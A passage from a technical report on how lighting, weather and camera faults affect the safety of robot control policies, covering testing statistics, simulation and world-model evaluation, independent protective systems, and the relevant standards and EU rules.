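ahead of that centre. At 1 metre a second and a height of 0.9 metres, this is 30 centimetres, so the robot usually has to take at least one more step, perhaps onto ground its cameras can no longer show. A safer response is to finish the step, stand with both feet down and then lower the body, if there is room. A delivery robot halfway across a road shouldn't stay there either.

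These arguments are based on mechanics. None of the monitors described here was tested on a walking robot or one carrying a hot or heavy load near people.

### Tying speed to visibility

A robot can also reduce its speed before anything goes wrong. Let $d$ be the distance at which it reliably detects a person in the current conditions, $t$ the time before its brakes act, $a$ its deceleration, and $w$ the speed of a person walking towards it. To stop before they meet, its speed $v$ has to satisfy

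$$(v+w)\,t+\frac{v^2}{2a}+\frac{wv}{a}\le d$$

The first term is how much the gap between the robot and the person shrinks before braking begins, the second is the robot's braking distance, and the third is how far the person walks while the robot brakes. The limits below are for a delivery robot with $t=1$ second and $a=1.5$ m/s², and a person walking at 1.6 m/s.

| Distance at which the robot detects a person | Highest safe speed |
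|---|---|
| 5 m | 1.35 m/s |
| 3 m | 0.62 m/s |
| 2 m | 0.19 m/s |
| 1.6 m | 0 |

When the detection distance falls from 5 to 3 metres, the robot has to slow down by more than half. A wet surface lowers the braking deceleration $a$, which reduces the speed limit further.

The difficult part is knowing $d$. Yang and colleagues, whose simulated car adapts its limits to the road surface, also estimate visibility. Their vision-language model labels the weather, the time of day and the artificial lighting, and the software converts these labels into a visibility score between 0 and 1. The car keeps more distance from the vehicle ahead when the score is lower. Adapting to visibility and adapting to grip improved the results in different ways.

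The labels are coarse, with "dense fog" as a single category. A delivery robot moving at 1.5 metres a second would also travel 3 metres between the model's updates. The labels come from the front camera, so a dirty lens could distort the estimate of visibility as well as the robot's view. An operator would do better to measure, in each kind of weather, how far away the robot detects a person in dark clothing, and to use the lowest speed limit whenever the robot can't tell which weather it is in.

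## How is robustness tested before a robot works near people?

A developer can test a policy in simulation first, then on the real robot with nobody in reach, and only then in a supervised trial with people nearby. This order limits the harm a bad policy can do during testing. The main difficulty is that showing a dangerous event is rare takes hundreds of rollouts in each condition, and researchers often run ten.

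### Listing the conditions and setting the pass marks

Testing starts from the robot's operating domain. For example, the developers of a hypothetical robot arm that clears cups in a care home kitchen might list five kinds of light (daylight, evening lamps, low sun through the window, one dim lamp and one flickering lamp), three camera states (clean, smeared and frozen) and four situations with people (nobody there, someone beside the arm, a hand reaching in, and someone walking past). This gives 5 × 3 × 4 = 60 combinations. Testing each item separately would take far fewer tests, but disturbances tend to do more harm together than their separate effects suggest.

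The developers also have to choose how severe each test condition should be. A sensible set includes the usual level, the worst level inside the operating domain, and a level outside that domain, where the robot should stop. Every extra level adds combinations, so splitting the smear into three strengths would raise the total from 60 to 100. But wide gaps between levels can miss the point where performance suddenly drops. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated test in which one policy succeeded every time with a bottle turned by 60 degrees and never with it turned by 80.

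Pass marks are best set before the first rollout. *ROBOGATE* (2026) describes a test for grasping robots with five pass marks. A policy passes if at least 92% of its grasps succeed, it drops the object in at most 3% of rollouts, it never collides, and its speed and missed grasps stay close to a baseline. The collision requirement is harder to meet over more rollouts, so it means little unless the number of rollouts is also given. A policy that collides on average once in 1,000 rollouts has a 90% chance of completing 100 rollouts without a collision, but only a 5% chance of completing 3,000.

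None of the five criteria covers whether the robot stops correctly. A tester needs to know both how often the robot stopped in time when it should have and how often it stopped for no reason, because the first figure alone would favour a robot that never moves. The table shows what the kitchen arm's developers could record at each stage.

| Stage | Success | Safety violations | Correct stops |
|---|---|---|---|
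| Simulation | Tasks completed in all 60 combinations | Simulated force, contacts and entries into forbidden zones | Response to black, frozen and smeared images |
| Real robot, nobody in reach | Tasks completed in selected combinations | Force on a dummy hand fitted with sensors | Distance from a dummy at which the arm stops |
| Supervised trial | Everyday tasks completed | Contacts, near misses and every time the supervisor steps in | Stops that were right, late or needless |

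### How well simulated and learned worlds predict real results

Developers can practically test every combination of conditions only in simulation. Simulation is most useful for finding the combinations in which the policy fails or becomes dangerous, so that developers can focus the slower real-world tests on them. This works only if the simulated failures resemble the real ones.

Zhang and colleagues, whose ROBOSNAP software builds a simulated scene from one photograph, compared π0.5's success rates on ten tasks in simulation and on a real robot. The correlation was 0.887, where 1 would mean that the paired rates fall exactly on a rising straight line. Even so, on one task the real robot succeeded 50.0% of the time and the simulated robot 73.3%. A high correlation also doesn't show that the rates match, because a simulator that halved every real success rate would still have a correlation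 of 1.

A newer approach replaces the hand-built simulator with a world model, a network that generates the images the robot's cameras would capture as it moves. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) adapted Google's video generator Veo 2 to a two-armed robot with four cameras. They checked its predictions against more than 1,600 real trials. The predictions ranked eight versions of a policy accurately but underestimated their success rates on the real robot.

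They then used an image editor to add coloured cloths, soft toys and unfamiliar objects to the scenes, and rebuilt the edited scenes in the laboratory. The generator correctly predicted that the toys would lower success rates the least and the unfamiliar objects the most. For the strongest policy, predicted and real success rates across these changes had a correlation of 0.86.

The same method can be used to look for behaviour that would be too dangerous to test with people. Given the instruction "Quick, grab the red block!", the arm in the generated video touched a human hand beside the block. The real arm did the same when the team rebuilt the scene with props. A search like this can show that a dangerous behaviour exists, but not how often it will occur.

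*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports an even better match, with a correlation of 0.983 between predicted and real success for six policies over 90 sessions each. However, its world model received each policy's series of movements as input, so the policies never had to react to a generated image. That kind of test can't show how a policy would respond to a foggy image.

In *WorldFailBench*, the policies did react to the generated images, and agreement with the reference, a conventional simulator called RoboTwin, was much worse. Across five policies, the best of seven world models reached a correlation of 0.597 with RoboTwin, while two runs of RoboTwin reached 0.942 with each other. Zhang, Tang and colleagues also picked 60 pairs of similar scenes between which a policy's success rate changed sharply. The world models understated the change in 400 of 420 comparisons (95.2%).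 For the turned bottle, where success fell from 100% to 0%, four models predicted an improvement, and the best two predicted a drop of only 20 points.

This is a serious weakness for robustness testing, because testers are looking for the conditions in which a policy suddenly fails. One likely cause is that world models learn mostly from successful recordings. In an example from *MiraBench* (2026), a model generated a clean lift of a milk carton that the robot had failed to lift in the original recording. The baseline model in *DreamTrue* (2026) also showed tasks being completed after failed grasps. Further training reduced its average error in success rates from 12.92 to 7.08 percentage points. In *Physical Canvas* (2026), extra supervision about the physical state of the scene raised the average correlation with real results from 0.602 to 0.885.

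Many of these systems use a vision-language model to score the generated videos, and those scores can also be wrong. *RoboWorld* (2026) shows GPT-4o giving high marks to videos in which almost nothing had moved.

For now, learned world models seem good enough to rank policies and search for hazards, but not to certify a failure rate. Comparisons with real robots mostly cover ordinary conditions or new objects, so they are weak evidence of the models' accuracy in darkness, in fog or with a blocked camera.

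### The real robot with nobody in reach

On the real robot, the tester has to change the chosen condition and keep everything else the same. The choice of tester can also affect the result. In *RoboChallenge*, three groups ran the same two tasks. The model developers got better results than the others because they noticed where the robot tended to succeed and placed the objects there. People new to the task got unstable results.

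*RoboChallenge* lays a reference image over the live camera picture, and the tester moves the objects until the two match. This lets the tester run the same starting position once in normal light and once in dim light. When a test compares several policies, the software can also select one at random without showing the tester which one.

Enclosing the workspace gives more control over the light. *VLA-REPLICA* (2026) used two light boxes to test seven models in more than 800 rollouts of 90 seconds each, which took over 20 hours in total. Because time was limited, each policy attempted each task variant only once.

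Testers need to control the camera as carefully as the lamps. Cowling advises them to compare the test images with the training images, lock the exposure, and log the exposure mode, gain, white balance, backlight compensation, autofocus, frame rate and flicker filter. These settings can reset without warning when someone reconnects a camera.

Locking the camera's exposure tests how well the policy itself handles changes in light. Tests of how the finished robot will behave should use automatic exposure, because the robot will normally work with it on. The kitchen arm needs both tests. If it passes with automatic exposure but fails with locked exposure, its robustness depends on the camera, and the developers should find the light level at which the camera can no longer compensate.

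At this stage a dummy can stand in for a person. It should sometimes wear dark clothes in front of a dark background. It should also move, because an arm that stops in time for a still figure may not stop in time for a hand that suddenly reaches in.

### Choosing which combinations to run

In factor-based testing, each test is a set of values, one for each factor, such as the light level or the camera position. Liao and colleagues tested a π0 policy on a UR5e arm with 121 object positions on the table, three table heights and three scene camera positions. They left out the places the arm couldn't reach and ran every remaining combination once, 804 for each of two tasks and 723 for the third. The 2,331 rollouts took roughly 39 hours, at about a minute each.

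They used these results to find out how many rollouts they could have saved. Their method, active testing, starts with 30 random combinations and trains a second, much smaller model to predict the robot's score in all the others. It then picks the combination whose result should be most informative, adds that result to the data and retrains the small model. One rule for picking works with a group of small networks and chooses the combination $x$ with the highest value of

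$$\alpha(x)=H[y\mid x]-\mathbb{E}_{\omega}\big[H[y\mid x,\omega]\big]$$

Here $y$ is the result of the rollout, $\omega$ is one network in the group, and $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If every network predicts a 50% chance of success, both terms are 1 bit and $\alpha$ is 0. The predictions are all the same, so another rollout would add little information. If half the networks predict certain success and the other half certain failure, $\alpha$ is 1 bit, and a single rollout shows which half is wrong.

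With a limit of 100 rollouts, active testing typically matched the best accuracy of random testing with 20 to 40 fewer rollouts. It needed 50 to 65 fewer on a measure that also rewards realistic uncertainty. If each rollout takes a minute, the first reduction saves only 20 to 40 minutes per task. It would matter more where each rollout takes more time or effort, such as filling a chamber with fog.

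The robot's score depended most on the object's position, slightly less on the camera and least on the table height. Liao and colleagues point out that this ranking reflects how far they moved each one: about 6 inches for the object, 2.5 feet for the camera and 1 inch for the table. When two things changed at once, the combined loss was roughly the sum of the separate losses. Adding the losses predicts a lower success rate than multiplying the fractions of success retained after each change. It also comes closer to the LIBERO-Plus result for changed light combined with noise, predicting 56.5% success when the measured rate was 54.0%.

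The study is a limited guide to bad light or weather. It kept the lighting constant, and it simulated the savings using results already collected. It also assumed that the policy behaves the same way each time in the same conditions, as the researchers had observed on their robot. On a less repeatable robot, one rollout per combination wouldn't be enough.

Active testing is good for finding weak spots, but it does not randomly sample the conditions the robot will work in. A developer who wants to state a failure rate needs a separate set of rollouts chosen at random.

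### How many rollouts are enough

Suppose the true probability of a safety violation in one rollout is $p$. The probability of seeing none in $n$ independent rollouts is $(1-p)^n$. To show with 95% confidence that $p$ is below 1%, this probability has to be at most 5% for a robot whose rate is exactly 1%:

$$0.99^{\,n}\le 0.05\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99}\approx 298.1$$

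So the robot needs 299 rollouts without a violation. The same formula gives the highest violation rate that is still plausible after $n$ rollouts without a violation, which is roughly $3/n$. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) lists the values for 20 and 50 rollouts.

| Rollouts without a violation | Violation rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
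| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

Weaker claims are cheaper. *CORE-RL* (2026) calculates that about 45 clean rollouts are enough to show a failure rate below 5% with 90% confidence.

For all 60 combinations in the kitchen, the 1% claim takes 60 × 299 = 17,940 rollouts. At a minute each, that is 299 hours, or more than seven working weeks. Even a robot with a violation rate of only 0.1% in every combination would have at least one violation in about 16 of the 60. The test plan therefore has to state in advance what happens after a violation. Allowing one violation per combination raises the number of rollouts needed for each from 299 to 473.

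An option that needs fewer rollouts is to draw 299 at random from the conditions the robot will meet. A sample with no failures limits the overall failure rate to 1%. But a condition that occurs 2% of the time would come up only about six times, and six successes are almost no evidence of reliability in that condition. A reasonable compromise would be to use a random sample for the overall rate and run full sets of 299 only in the few combinations of conditions that looked most dangerous in simulation.

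Even a 1% failure rate is high for a machine that works all day. *What "Safe Robot" Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) gives the example of a robot that acts as intended 99% of the time and makes 10,000 movements a day, 100 of which are mistakes. Most of those may be harmless. But if the kitchen arm did 200 tasks a day with a 1% violation rate per task, it would average two violations a day. Showing that it averages fewer than one a year would take about 219,000 rollouts without a violation, or five months of testing around the clock. Rollouts alone can't realistically prove that level of safety, which is a strong reason to have protective systems that don't depend on the policy.

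#### When 300 rollouts count as 77

The formula assumes that the rollouts are independent. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark in which a robot does one job after another without a reset, warns that each job depends on the state left by earlier ones, so counting jobs as independent trials understates the uncertainty. Rollouts on the same afternoon also have the same light, dust on the lens and operator.

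A standard correction divides the number of rollouts $n$ by $1+(m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of rollouts per session and $\rho$ is the correlation between them. With ten sessions of 30 rollouts and a correlation of 0.1, the 300 rollouts are equivalent to about $300/3.9\approx 77$ independent ones. Even if none of them has a violation, the violation rate could still be nearly 4%. For tests in fog, the relevant count is the number of foggy days. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) makes a similar point about unfamiliar objects, where the relevant count is the number of objects rather than the number of attempts.

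### What ten rollouts can miss

If seven of ten rollouts succeed, the 95% interval for the true success rate runs from 40% to 89%, according to *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026). If all ten succeed, the interval still extends down to 72%. *RoboLab* (2026) recommends at least 100 rollouts for conclusions about a single task, which narrows the uncertainty to about 10 percentage points either way.

Comparing two conditions is even harder. Cowling calculated that ten rollouts in each would have only about a 12% chance of detecting a fall in success from 70% to 40%. If the robot succeeds in seven of ten rollouts in normal light, it would have to succeed in no more than one of ten in the other condition for the difference to be statistically significant under the usual exact test.

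An accidental repeat in the same experiment shows how noisy such a test is. Cowling ran the Diffusion Policy twice in low light, ten minutes apart. It succeeded in seven of ten rollouts both times, but the two runs had the same outcome at only six of the ten ball positions. Chance alone would give 5.8 matches on average, since $0.7\times0.7+0.3\times0.3=0.58$. Ten positions are too few to prove that position doesn't matter, and across both light levels and all four policies the outcomes matched more often than chance would predict. But if the lamp had been changed between the two runs, a tester could easily have credited it when the robot succeeded at a position where it had failed before.

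The usual formula for the number of rollouts needed in each of two conditions, with success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ and their mean $\bar p$, is

$$n=\frac{\Big(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)}+0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\Big)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

For an 80% chance of detecting a fall in success rate from 70% to 40%, testers need 42 rollouts per condition. For a fall from 70% to 60%, they need 356, a figure *Physical AI* also gives. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* reports that the Toyota Research Institute's robot team runs 50 real and 200 simulated rollouts per task, policy and condition, with testers who don't know which policy is running. That is enough to detect a large drop in dim light, but not a drop of ten points. The same team warns that many robotics papers may be "measuring statistical noise".

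Sequential tests can reduce the number of trials needed by stopping as soon as the evidence is strong enough. *Physical AI* cites one that saved up to 32% of the trials, and *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends the idea to graded scores, which carry more information than success or failure alone. The stopping rule has to be part of the statistical method, because someone who checks an ordinary test after every rollout and stops at the first significant result will find differences that don't exist.

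### The supervised trial

A supervised trial exposes the robot to people who behave unpredictably and to disturbances that nobody listed, both of which the laboratory tests left out. The kitchen arm could start at low speed with low force limits while a trained person holds a stop button. The staff should know that it is a trial.

The log should include every intervention by the supervisor, even needless stops. If the supervisor presses the stop button each time the arm approaches someone's hand, the log may show no contact even though the robot would have hit people otherwise. Each intervention should therefore count as a possible violation until someone has reviewed the recording. To estimate what would have happened without the intervention, the developers can also rebuild the scene in simulation and let the policy continue.

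The trial has to last long enough to include the rare conditions in the operating domain. A 30-day trial of a delivery robot could easily pass without fog, especially if foggy days come in clusters. In that case, the operator can extend the trial or approve the robot only for the weather in which it was tested.

Approval also applies only to the system that was tested. *Physical AI* notes that changing how often a robot receives control commands, or how many past images its policy uses, alters the system under evaluation. A robot with an updated policy or a new camera should therefore return at least to the test stage where nobody is within its reach.

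### What developers publish about their tests

Developers publish far more about what their robots can do than about how often the robots cause harm. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), the model card for a VLA that runs on the robot's own computer, is fairly typical. It reports that success rates on two new robots rose to 53.3% and 75.6% with more training data. It lists collision rates, motion quality and robustness in unfamiliar conditions among the safety measures the company tracked, but gives no figures for them. It doesn't mention light, weather or camera faults.

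According to the card, Google DeepMind evaluated the model mainly on stationary two-armed robots, and the risks of mobile robots are outside the card's scope. The card recommends separate controllers for avoiding collisions and limiting force, as Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device Model Card* had already done in 2025.

Some tests check whether a robot stops when it should, which most robot benchmarks leave out. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* presents a model that plans and supervises a robot's actions, and reports that the model halted a humanoid when a person was nearby and let it resume once the area was clear. A new benchmark from Google DeepMind (2026), ASIMOV-Agentic, measures whether such a model refuses unsafe commands and asks for human help when it is uncertain.

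Google DeepMind's tests don't guarantee safety, and the company doesn't present them as a guarantee. Its *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes stopping for people as ongoing research and "not a guaranteed safety-rated system", and says the company hasn't tested its models on every make of robot. The ER 2 model card (Google DeepMind, 2026) refers readers to the card for Gemini 3.5 Flash, a general-purpose model, for known limitations.

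Buyers of home robots may not know which tasks the policy will do alone. Fortune (2025) reports that the humanoid NEO, made by the company 1X, sometimes fell over, and that it did none of its tasks autonomously in a newspaper reporter's test. OODA Loop's *1X NEO household robot set to launch by the end of 2026* reports that, before the planned launch, 1X had still not specified which functions would work without remote human help. A remote operator and a policy fail in different ways, so a good record under remote control is no evidence that the policy is safe in the same home.

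## Is environmental robustness a precondition for safe deployment?

The robot as a whole must be environmentally robust before it can be deployed safely, but the policy that moves it only sometimes needs to be. A policy that makes wild movements in a steamy kitchen can still be part of a safe robot if something else stops the arm before it reaches anyone. But stopping the arm does little about a cup of hot coffee that is already tipping over, so in that case the policy itself has to cope with the steam.

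### The argument

The case for calling robustness a precondition rests on three premises.

1. A robot may work near people only if the risk of harm stays low in every condition it is likely to meet there.
2. Those conditions include poor light, dirty lenses and blocked views.
3. In such conditions the policy's movements can cause harm, unless something independent of the policy prevents it.

For deployment to be safe, either the policy must keep its movements safe in bad conditions or something independent of it must prevent harm. The policy itself has to be robust only if no independent protection is good enough.

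The argument is also about avoiding harm rather than completing tasks. A robot that safely stands still whenever the light fails fully meets its requirement, even though the robot's success rate in the dark is zero.

Most of the evidence that bad images lead to dangerous movements comes from simulation, including the earlier tests with frozen cameras. A robot will certainly encounter bad conditions in a home, but perhaps not in a factory cell with fixed lamps.

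### Certified sensors and force limits

Factories have long kept people safe around machines that cannot sense their surroundings. A typical safeguard is a laser scanner that sweeps a horizontal plane near the floor. If a leg enters a set zone, a safety controller stops the robot, regardless of what the policy has commanded. This raises the question of whether a robot controlled by a VLA needs anything more.

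The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, includes two methods of this kind for robots that work without a fence. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, by a member of the ISO robotics committee, describes both. In speed and separation monitoring, the robot slows down or stops to keep its distance from a person. In power and force limiting, the robot may touch people, but only within limits on force and pressure. The standard distinguishes a hand that the robot clamps from an arm that it pushes aside, because a trapped hand can't get away.

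For an arm that hits or squeezes someone, this objection is largely right. Force limiting is especially useful in bad light because it usually relies on motor currents, torque sensors or a touch-sensitive skin, none of which needs light. Separation monitoring has more gaps. For example, a scanner at shin height won't detect a hand reaching across the table.

Certification also doesn't cover every way a protective stop can fail. According to IBF Solutions, the default for a protective stop is "performance level d". In the companion standard ISO 13849-1, this corresponds to less than one dangerous failure per million hours of operation. That rate includes faults such as a broken relay, but not cases where a scanner works as designed and gets too weak an echo through steam.

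ISO 21448, from 2022, covers this kind of hazard, where a system is dangerous even though nothing in it is broken. Developers look for conditions that trigger such failures, such as glare, reduce the risk from the ones they find, and argue that the ones they haven't found are rare enough. Robot makers can borrow this method, but the standard was written for road vehicles.

### When the protection fails in the same steam

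Independent protection is most valuable if it fails at different times from the policy. Let $p(c)$ be the share of tasks that take place in condition $c$, $h(c)$ the probability that the policy makes a dangerous movement in such a task, and $f(c)$ the probability that the protection then fails to prevent harm. The overall risk per task is

$$R=\sum_c p(c)\,h(c)\,f(c)$$

Take an invented kitchen that is clear for 98% of tasks and steamy for 2%. In clear air, the policy makes a dangerous movement in 0.1% of tasks and the protection misses 0.1% of those. In steam, both figures are 10%. Then

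$$R=0.98\times0.001\times0.001+0.02\times0.1\times0.1\approx 0.0002$$

or one harmful event in about 5,000 tasks. An engineer who measured the two systems separately would find that each fails 0.298% of the time on average. Multiplying these averages gives one event in about 113,000 tasks, which is far too optimistic. Nearly all the risk comes from the steam.

In this example, making the policy ten times safer in steam would reduce the risk to one event in about 48,000 tasks. If the robot instead recognised the steam and safely stopped before 99% of the steamy tasks, the risk would fall to one in about 336,000, with no change to the policy.

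The EU's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, requires protective devices to "remain fully effective or give a stop command". A scanner blinded by steam should therefore stop the robot. These stops cause downtime, which gives owners a reason to switch the protective devices off.

Nvidia describes a controlled way of doing that in Halos for Robotics, a safety system it announced in June 2026. In its example, an autonomous forklift loading a trailer crawls or stops because its sensors mistake the trailer walls and cargo for obstacles. Cameras mounted in the building watch the loading area, and when nobody is there, Halos temporarily mutes the forklift's onboard protection. If a worker steps in, the protection comes back on. The final decision is made on a part of the chip that is physically separate from the main AI computing.

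While the onboard protection is off, safety depends on the building's cameras. Halos includes a monitor that checks for blocked cameras, lost connections and images unlike the training data. If it detects a problem, such as a failed lamp or steam on a lens, the system reactivates the onboard sensors. The design is sensible, and the testing company TÜV Rheinland has inspected the concept for the forklift. But it works only if the monitor detects the change, and one classifier of unfamiliar images described earlier missed more than a quarter of lighting changes. Steam that covers a camera lens may also impair the onboard sensors.

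### A narrower operating domain

A manufacturer can also limit the conditions in which a robot operates. If the robot may work only indoors, under fixed lamps and with clean cameras, nobody has to show that it works in fog. This is often the cheapest way to make a robot safer. A fence is the extreme case, because it removes people from the operating domain.

An operating domain written in the manual protects people only if the robot can detect that it has left the domain or somebody keeps it inside. Keeping it inside is much harder in a home than in a warehouse, which can keep its lights on and control who comes in. In *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, Koetsier (2026) reports that Erikk Cass of the data company iMerit warns about homes with children, pets and clutter, where the light changes and objects are partly hidden.

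The Machinery Regulation doesn't let a manufacturer rely on the manual either, because the design has to allow for reasonably foreseeable misuse. This is use that the instructions don't intend but that results from "readily predictable human behaviour". Running a kitchen robot in the evening with one lamp on would surely count. The safety requirements also apply in foreseeable abnormal situations, which presumably include a power cut that puts out the lights.

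Narrowing the domain therefore reduces how much robustness a robot needs, but never to zero. Even a robot approved only for bright rooms has to act safely in the seconds after the lights go out.

### Light, weak robots

A small robot with weak motors can't do much damage by pushing someone. ISO 10218 now has a separate class for very weak robots that pose no significant hazard. According to IBF Solutions, these robots are usually required to meet performance level b, which allows up to ten times as many dangerous failures per hour as level d. Some companies also limit the physical harm that larger robots can do. Cobot, for example, builds wheeled robots with arms that move at walking speed and don't have a crushing grip, according to a Wall Street Journal report by John Keilman that Mint republished.

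Even a weak robot can be dangerous if it is holding a dangerous object. If an arm presses with 50 newtons, roughly the weight of 5 kilograms, the pressure is 5 newtons per square centimetre through a rubber pad of 10 square centimetres, but 5,000 through a knife tip of 1 square millimetre. ISO 10218 therefore limits pressure as well as force. A robot that is harmless with empty hands needs a new assessment for each kind of object it picks up, and a general-purpose robot is supposed to pick up almost anything.

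### A remote operator

A remote operator can help a robot that can wait safely, but is too slow to prevent sudden contact. If the video delay and the operator's reaction together take 1.5 seconds, an arm moving at half a metre a second travels 75 centimetres before the operator can intervene. Operators also make mistakes, and Coco Robotics partly blamed operator error for its bus shelter crash.

The European Union's regulation allows remote supervision of autonomous mobile machines to supplement protection but not replace it. The supervisor may only stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position, and only while the protective devices work and the supervisor can see the working area, directly or through cameras. The machine must carry out its safety functions by itself, even when following remote orders. Designers are also supposed to avoid "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration",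 which would include watching a robot that almost never fails.

A lost connection must not create a hazard, either. Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* reports that the company's humanoid, Digit, once had a safety controller outside its body and would fall over if communication with the robot broke down.

### Hazards that remain

Protection that stops the arm or limits its force works against some hazards much better than others.

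| Hazard | Does stopping near people help? | Does a force limit help? |
|---|---|---|
| The arm hits or squeezes someone | Yes, if the sensors detect the person in time | Yes |
| The robot drops a heavy object | Only if the gripper keeps its hold | No |
| A hot drink spills | Partly, but a sudden stop can cause the spill | No |
| A knife or pair of scissors touches someone | Yes, if the sensors detect the person in time | Very little |
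| The robot hands over the wrong medicine | No | No |
| A humanoid falls on someone | Not if stopping makes it fall | No |

Handovers are the hardest case for separation monitoring because the robot has to bring an object to a person. According to eWeek's *Nvidia’s New ‘Halos’ System Aims to Make Robots Safer Around Humans*, humanoids can't simply avoid all physical contact. Rachman and colleagues imagine care-home robots that carry pots of coffee and hand residents their cups. A robot that stops a metre away from everyone can't do this job. If it comes closer with limited force, it can still pour coffee into someone's lap because steam on the lens made it misjudge where the person's hand was.

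Falls involve far more energy than most contact with an arm. Digit 5, Agility's newest humanoid, weighs 129 kilograms, according to techAU's *Agility Robotics lifts the cage*. If its centre of mass drops by 0.8 metres, which is a rough guess for a robot 1.81 metres tall, the fall releases

$$E=mgh=129\times9.8\times0.8\approx 1{,}000\ \text{joules}$$

An arm with a moving mass of 10 kilograms has about 0.3 joules of kinetic energy at 250 millimetres a second, the highest speed that ISO 10218 allows in its reduced-speed mode. A humanoid can fall even when its cameras work well. Rachman and colleagues note that a strong wind can make one fall.

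Some of these hazards have simple solutions that don't require a better policy. A robot can carry coffee in a cup with a locking lid, or put it on a table and back away before the resident picks it up. Knives can be kept out of its reach. Wheels and a heavy base make a fall much less likely, and Mint reports that Dexmate builds its robots this way. But each solution removes something that a general-purpose robot was supposed to do.

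### Necessary for what?

For safe deployment, the whole robot must keep harm rare in every condition it is likely to meet. The four objections are consistent with this requirement, because each describes a different way to meet it. Requiring the policy itself to keep working in those conditions is a separate claim, and it holds only where nothing else prevents the harm, such as when the robot carries an open cup of coffee, picks the wrong medicine bottle or steps on a bad foothold.

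A robust policy is worth having even where it isn't strictly necessary for safety. It makes fewer dangerous movements, so people's safety depends less on the safeguards working every time. It also keeps the robot useful, since a care home won't keep a robot for long if it stops every evening at dusk, even if it stops safely.

Robustness is also not sufficient for safe deployment. The LIBERO policies described earlier had high success rates but often broke safety rules, even with undisturbed cameras. A policy that presses too hard in sunshine and equally hard in fog is consistent but still dangerous. Robustness to weather also doesn't protect a robot against a worn gripper or a bad instruction.

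### What the rules require

The rules below mostly regulate protective functions, so their requirements for a neural network depend largely on whether it performs such a function. None of them simply requires a robot policy to work in poor lighting.

The Machinery Regulation comes closest to a general duty of environmental robustness. Control systems must withstand "intended and unintended external influences" where the risks warrant it. A machine must not drop what it is holding or fall over, and if it is designed to work autonomously with self-evolving behaviour, it must stay within its defined task and movement space. It must also have built-in lighting where a lack of it is likely to cause a risk. This requirement was presumably written for human operators, but the lighting could also help a robot's cameras if the policy has trained under it. Where the state of the art makes a requirement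 impossible to meet, the manufacturer must come as close as possible.

An outside body must assess any machine-learning system that has "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" and performs a safety function. This requirement probably doesn't apply to a VLA that only chooses movements while a conventional scanner protects people. It might apply to a neural network that detects people and triggers the stop, though it is arguable whether the wording covers a network that no longer learns after it is sold.

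Until July 2026, such a network was also due to come under the AI Act's full rules for high-risk systems. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that the EU has moved these rules into machinery law to avoid overlap. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, the European Commission must write requirements that reflect those in the AI Act, including robustness against errors and faults. EUROGIP cautions that the practical effect will depend on what the Commission writes. Until the new requirements take effect, the Machinery Regulation's general safety requirements still apply.

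International standards are voluntary, but they give manufacturers concrete tests and limits. They also divide robots by where they work, which suits humanoids poorly because a humanoid could work anywhere. The first part of ISO 10218 excludes household products and service robots that the public can access (ISO, 2025). ISO 13482 covers service robots for personal and commercial use, including the conditions for physical contact with people. ISO 25785-1, the planned standard for robots that must balance, applies only to workplaces that restrict public access. According to ISO, it excludes hazards from extreme climates and from loads such as molten metal or acid. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025), a review of 121 studies, also found that key safety standards lag behind the technology.

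Protective sensors have their own standards. The IEC 61496 series covers devices such as light curtains and laser scanners, and its tests include interference from other light sources. IEC TS 62998-1, from 2019, covers a broader range of sensors used to protect people, including combinations of sensors, and addresses the effects of the surroundings. For a robot in steam or rain, these documents are at least as relevant as any benchmark of its policy.

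| Rule | State in early December 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218 | New edition since February 2025; harmonised in September 2026 under the EU's outgoing Machinery Directive | IBF Solutions |
| ISO 13482 | 2014 edition; the final draft of its replacement had reached the approval stage by June | ISO |
| ISO 25785-1 | Not yet published; expected by mid-2028 | Mint |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Applies from 20 January 2027 | European Union |
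| AI requirements for machinery | Must apply by 2 August 2028 | EUROGIP |

A manufacturer that follows a harmonised standard can presume that its machine meets the legal requirements the standard covers. This standard is harmonised under the old directive, which the new regulation replaces in January.

### How companies handle it in 2026

Agility developed the independent approach step by step with Digit. The third generation had only a remote emergency stop. After the trouble with the external controller, the company put a separate safety computer inside the robot to intervene if the main software makes a bad decision. It also added a stop that brings Digit to rest in a controlled way before the power goes off. Agility decided that even this wasn't enough to guarantee people's safety, so every Digit it has deployed works behind physical barriers.

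Agility's latest humanoid, Digit 5, is supposed to work alongside people instead of behind barriers. Agility unveiled it in September, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026). When the robot detects a person, it can walk around them, stop, or sit down, and a separate safety controller triggers the response if someone comes too close. Sitting is a good way to address the risk of falling because it lowers the centre of mass while the robot still has power.

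Digit 5 also shows that when a company stops relying on the policy for safety, the system that detects people has to be robust instead. According to TecnoAndroid's *Digit 5 di Agility Robotics si accovaccia per evitare gli urti*, Agility's technology chief, Pras Velagapudi, would say only that the sensors that detect people are of a few different types based on vision. If cameras and neural networks now protect people, they have to work in dim aisles and behind dirty lenses, and the evidence for that has to be much stronger than for a policy that only moves boxes. Agility seems aware of this, since its principles include measuring how its AI models fail and watching for conditions that nobody anticipated during development.

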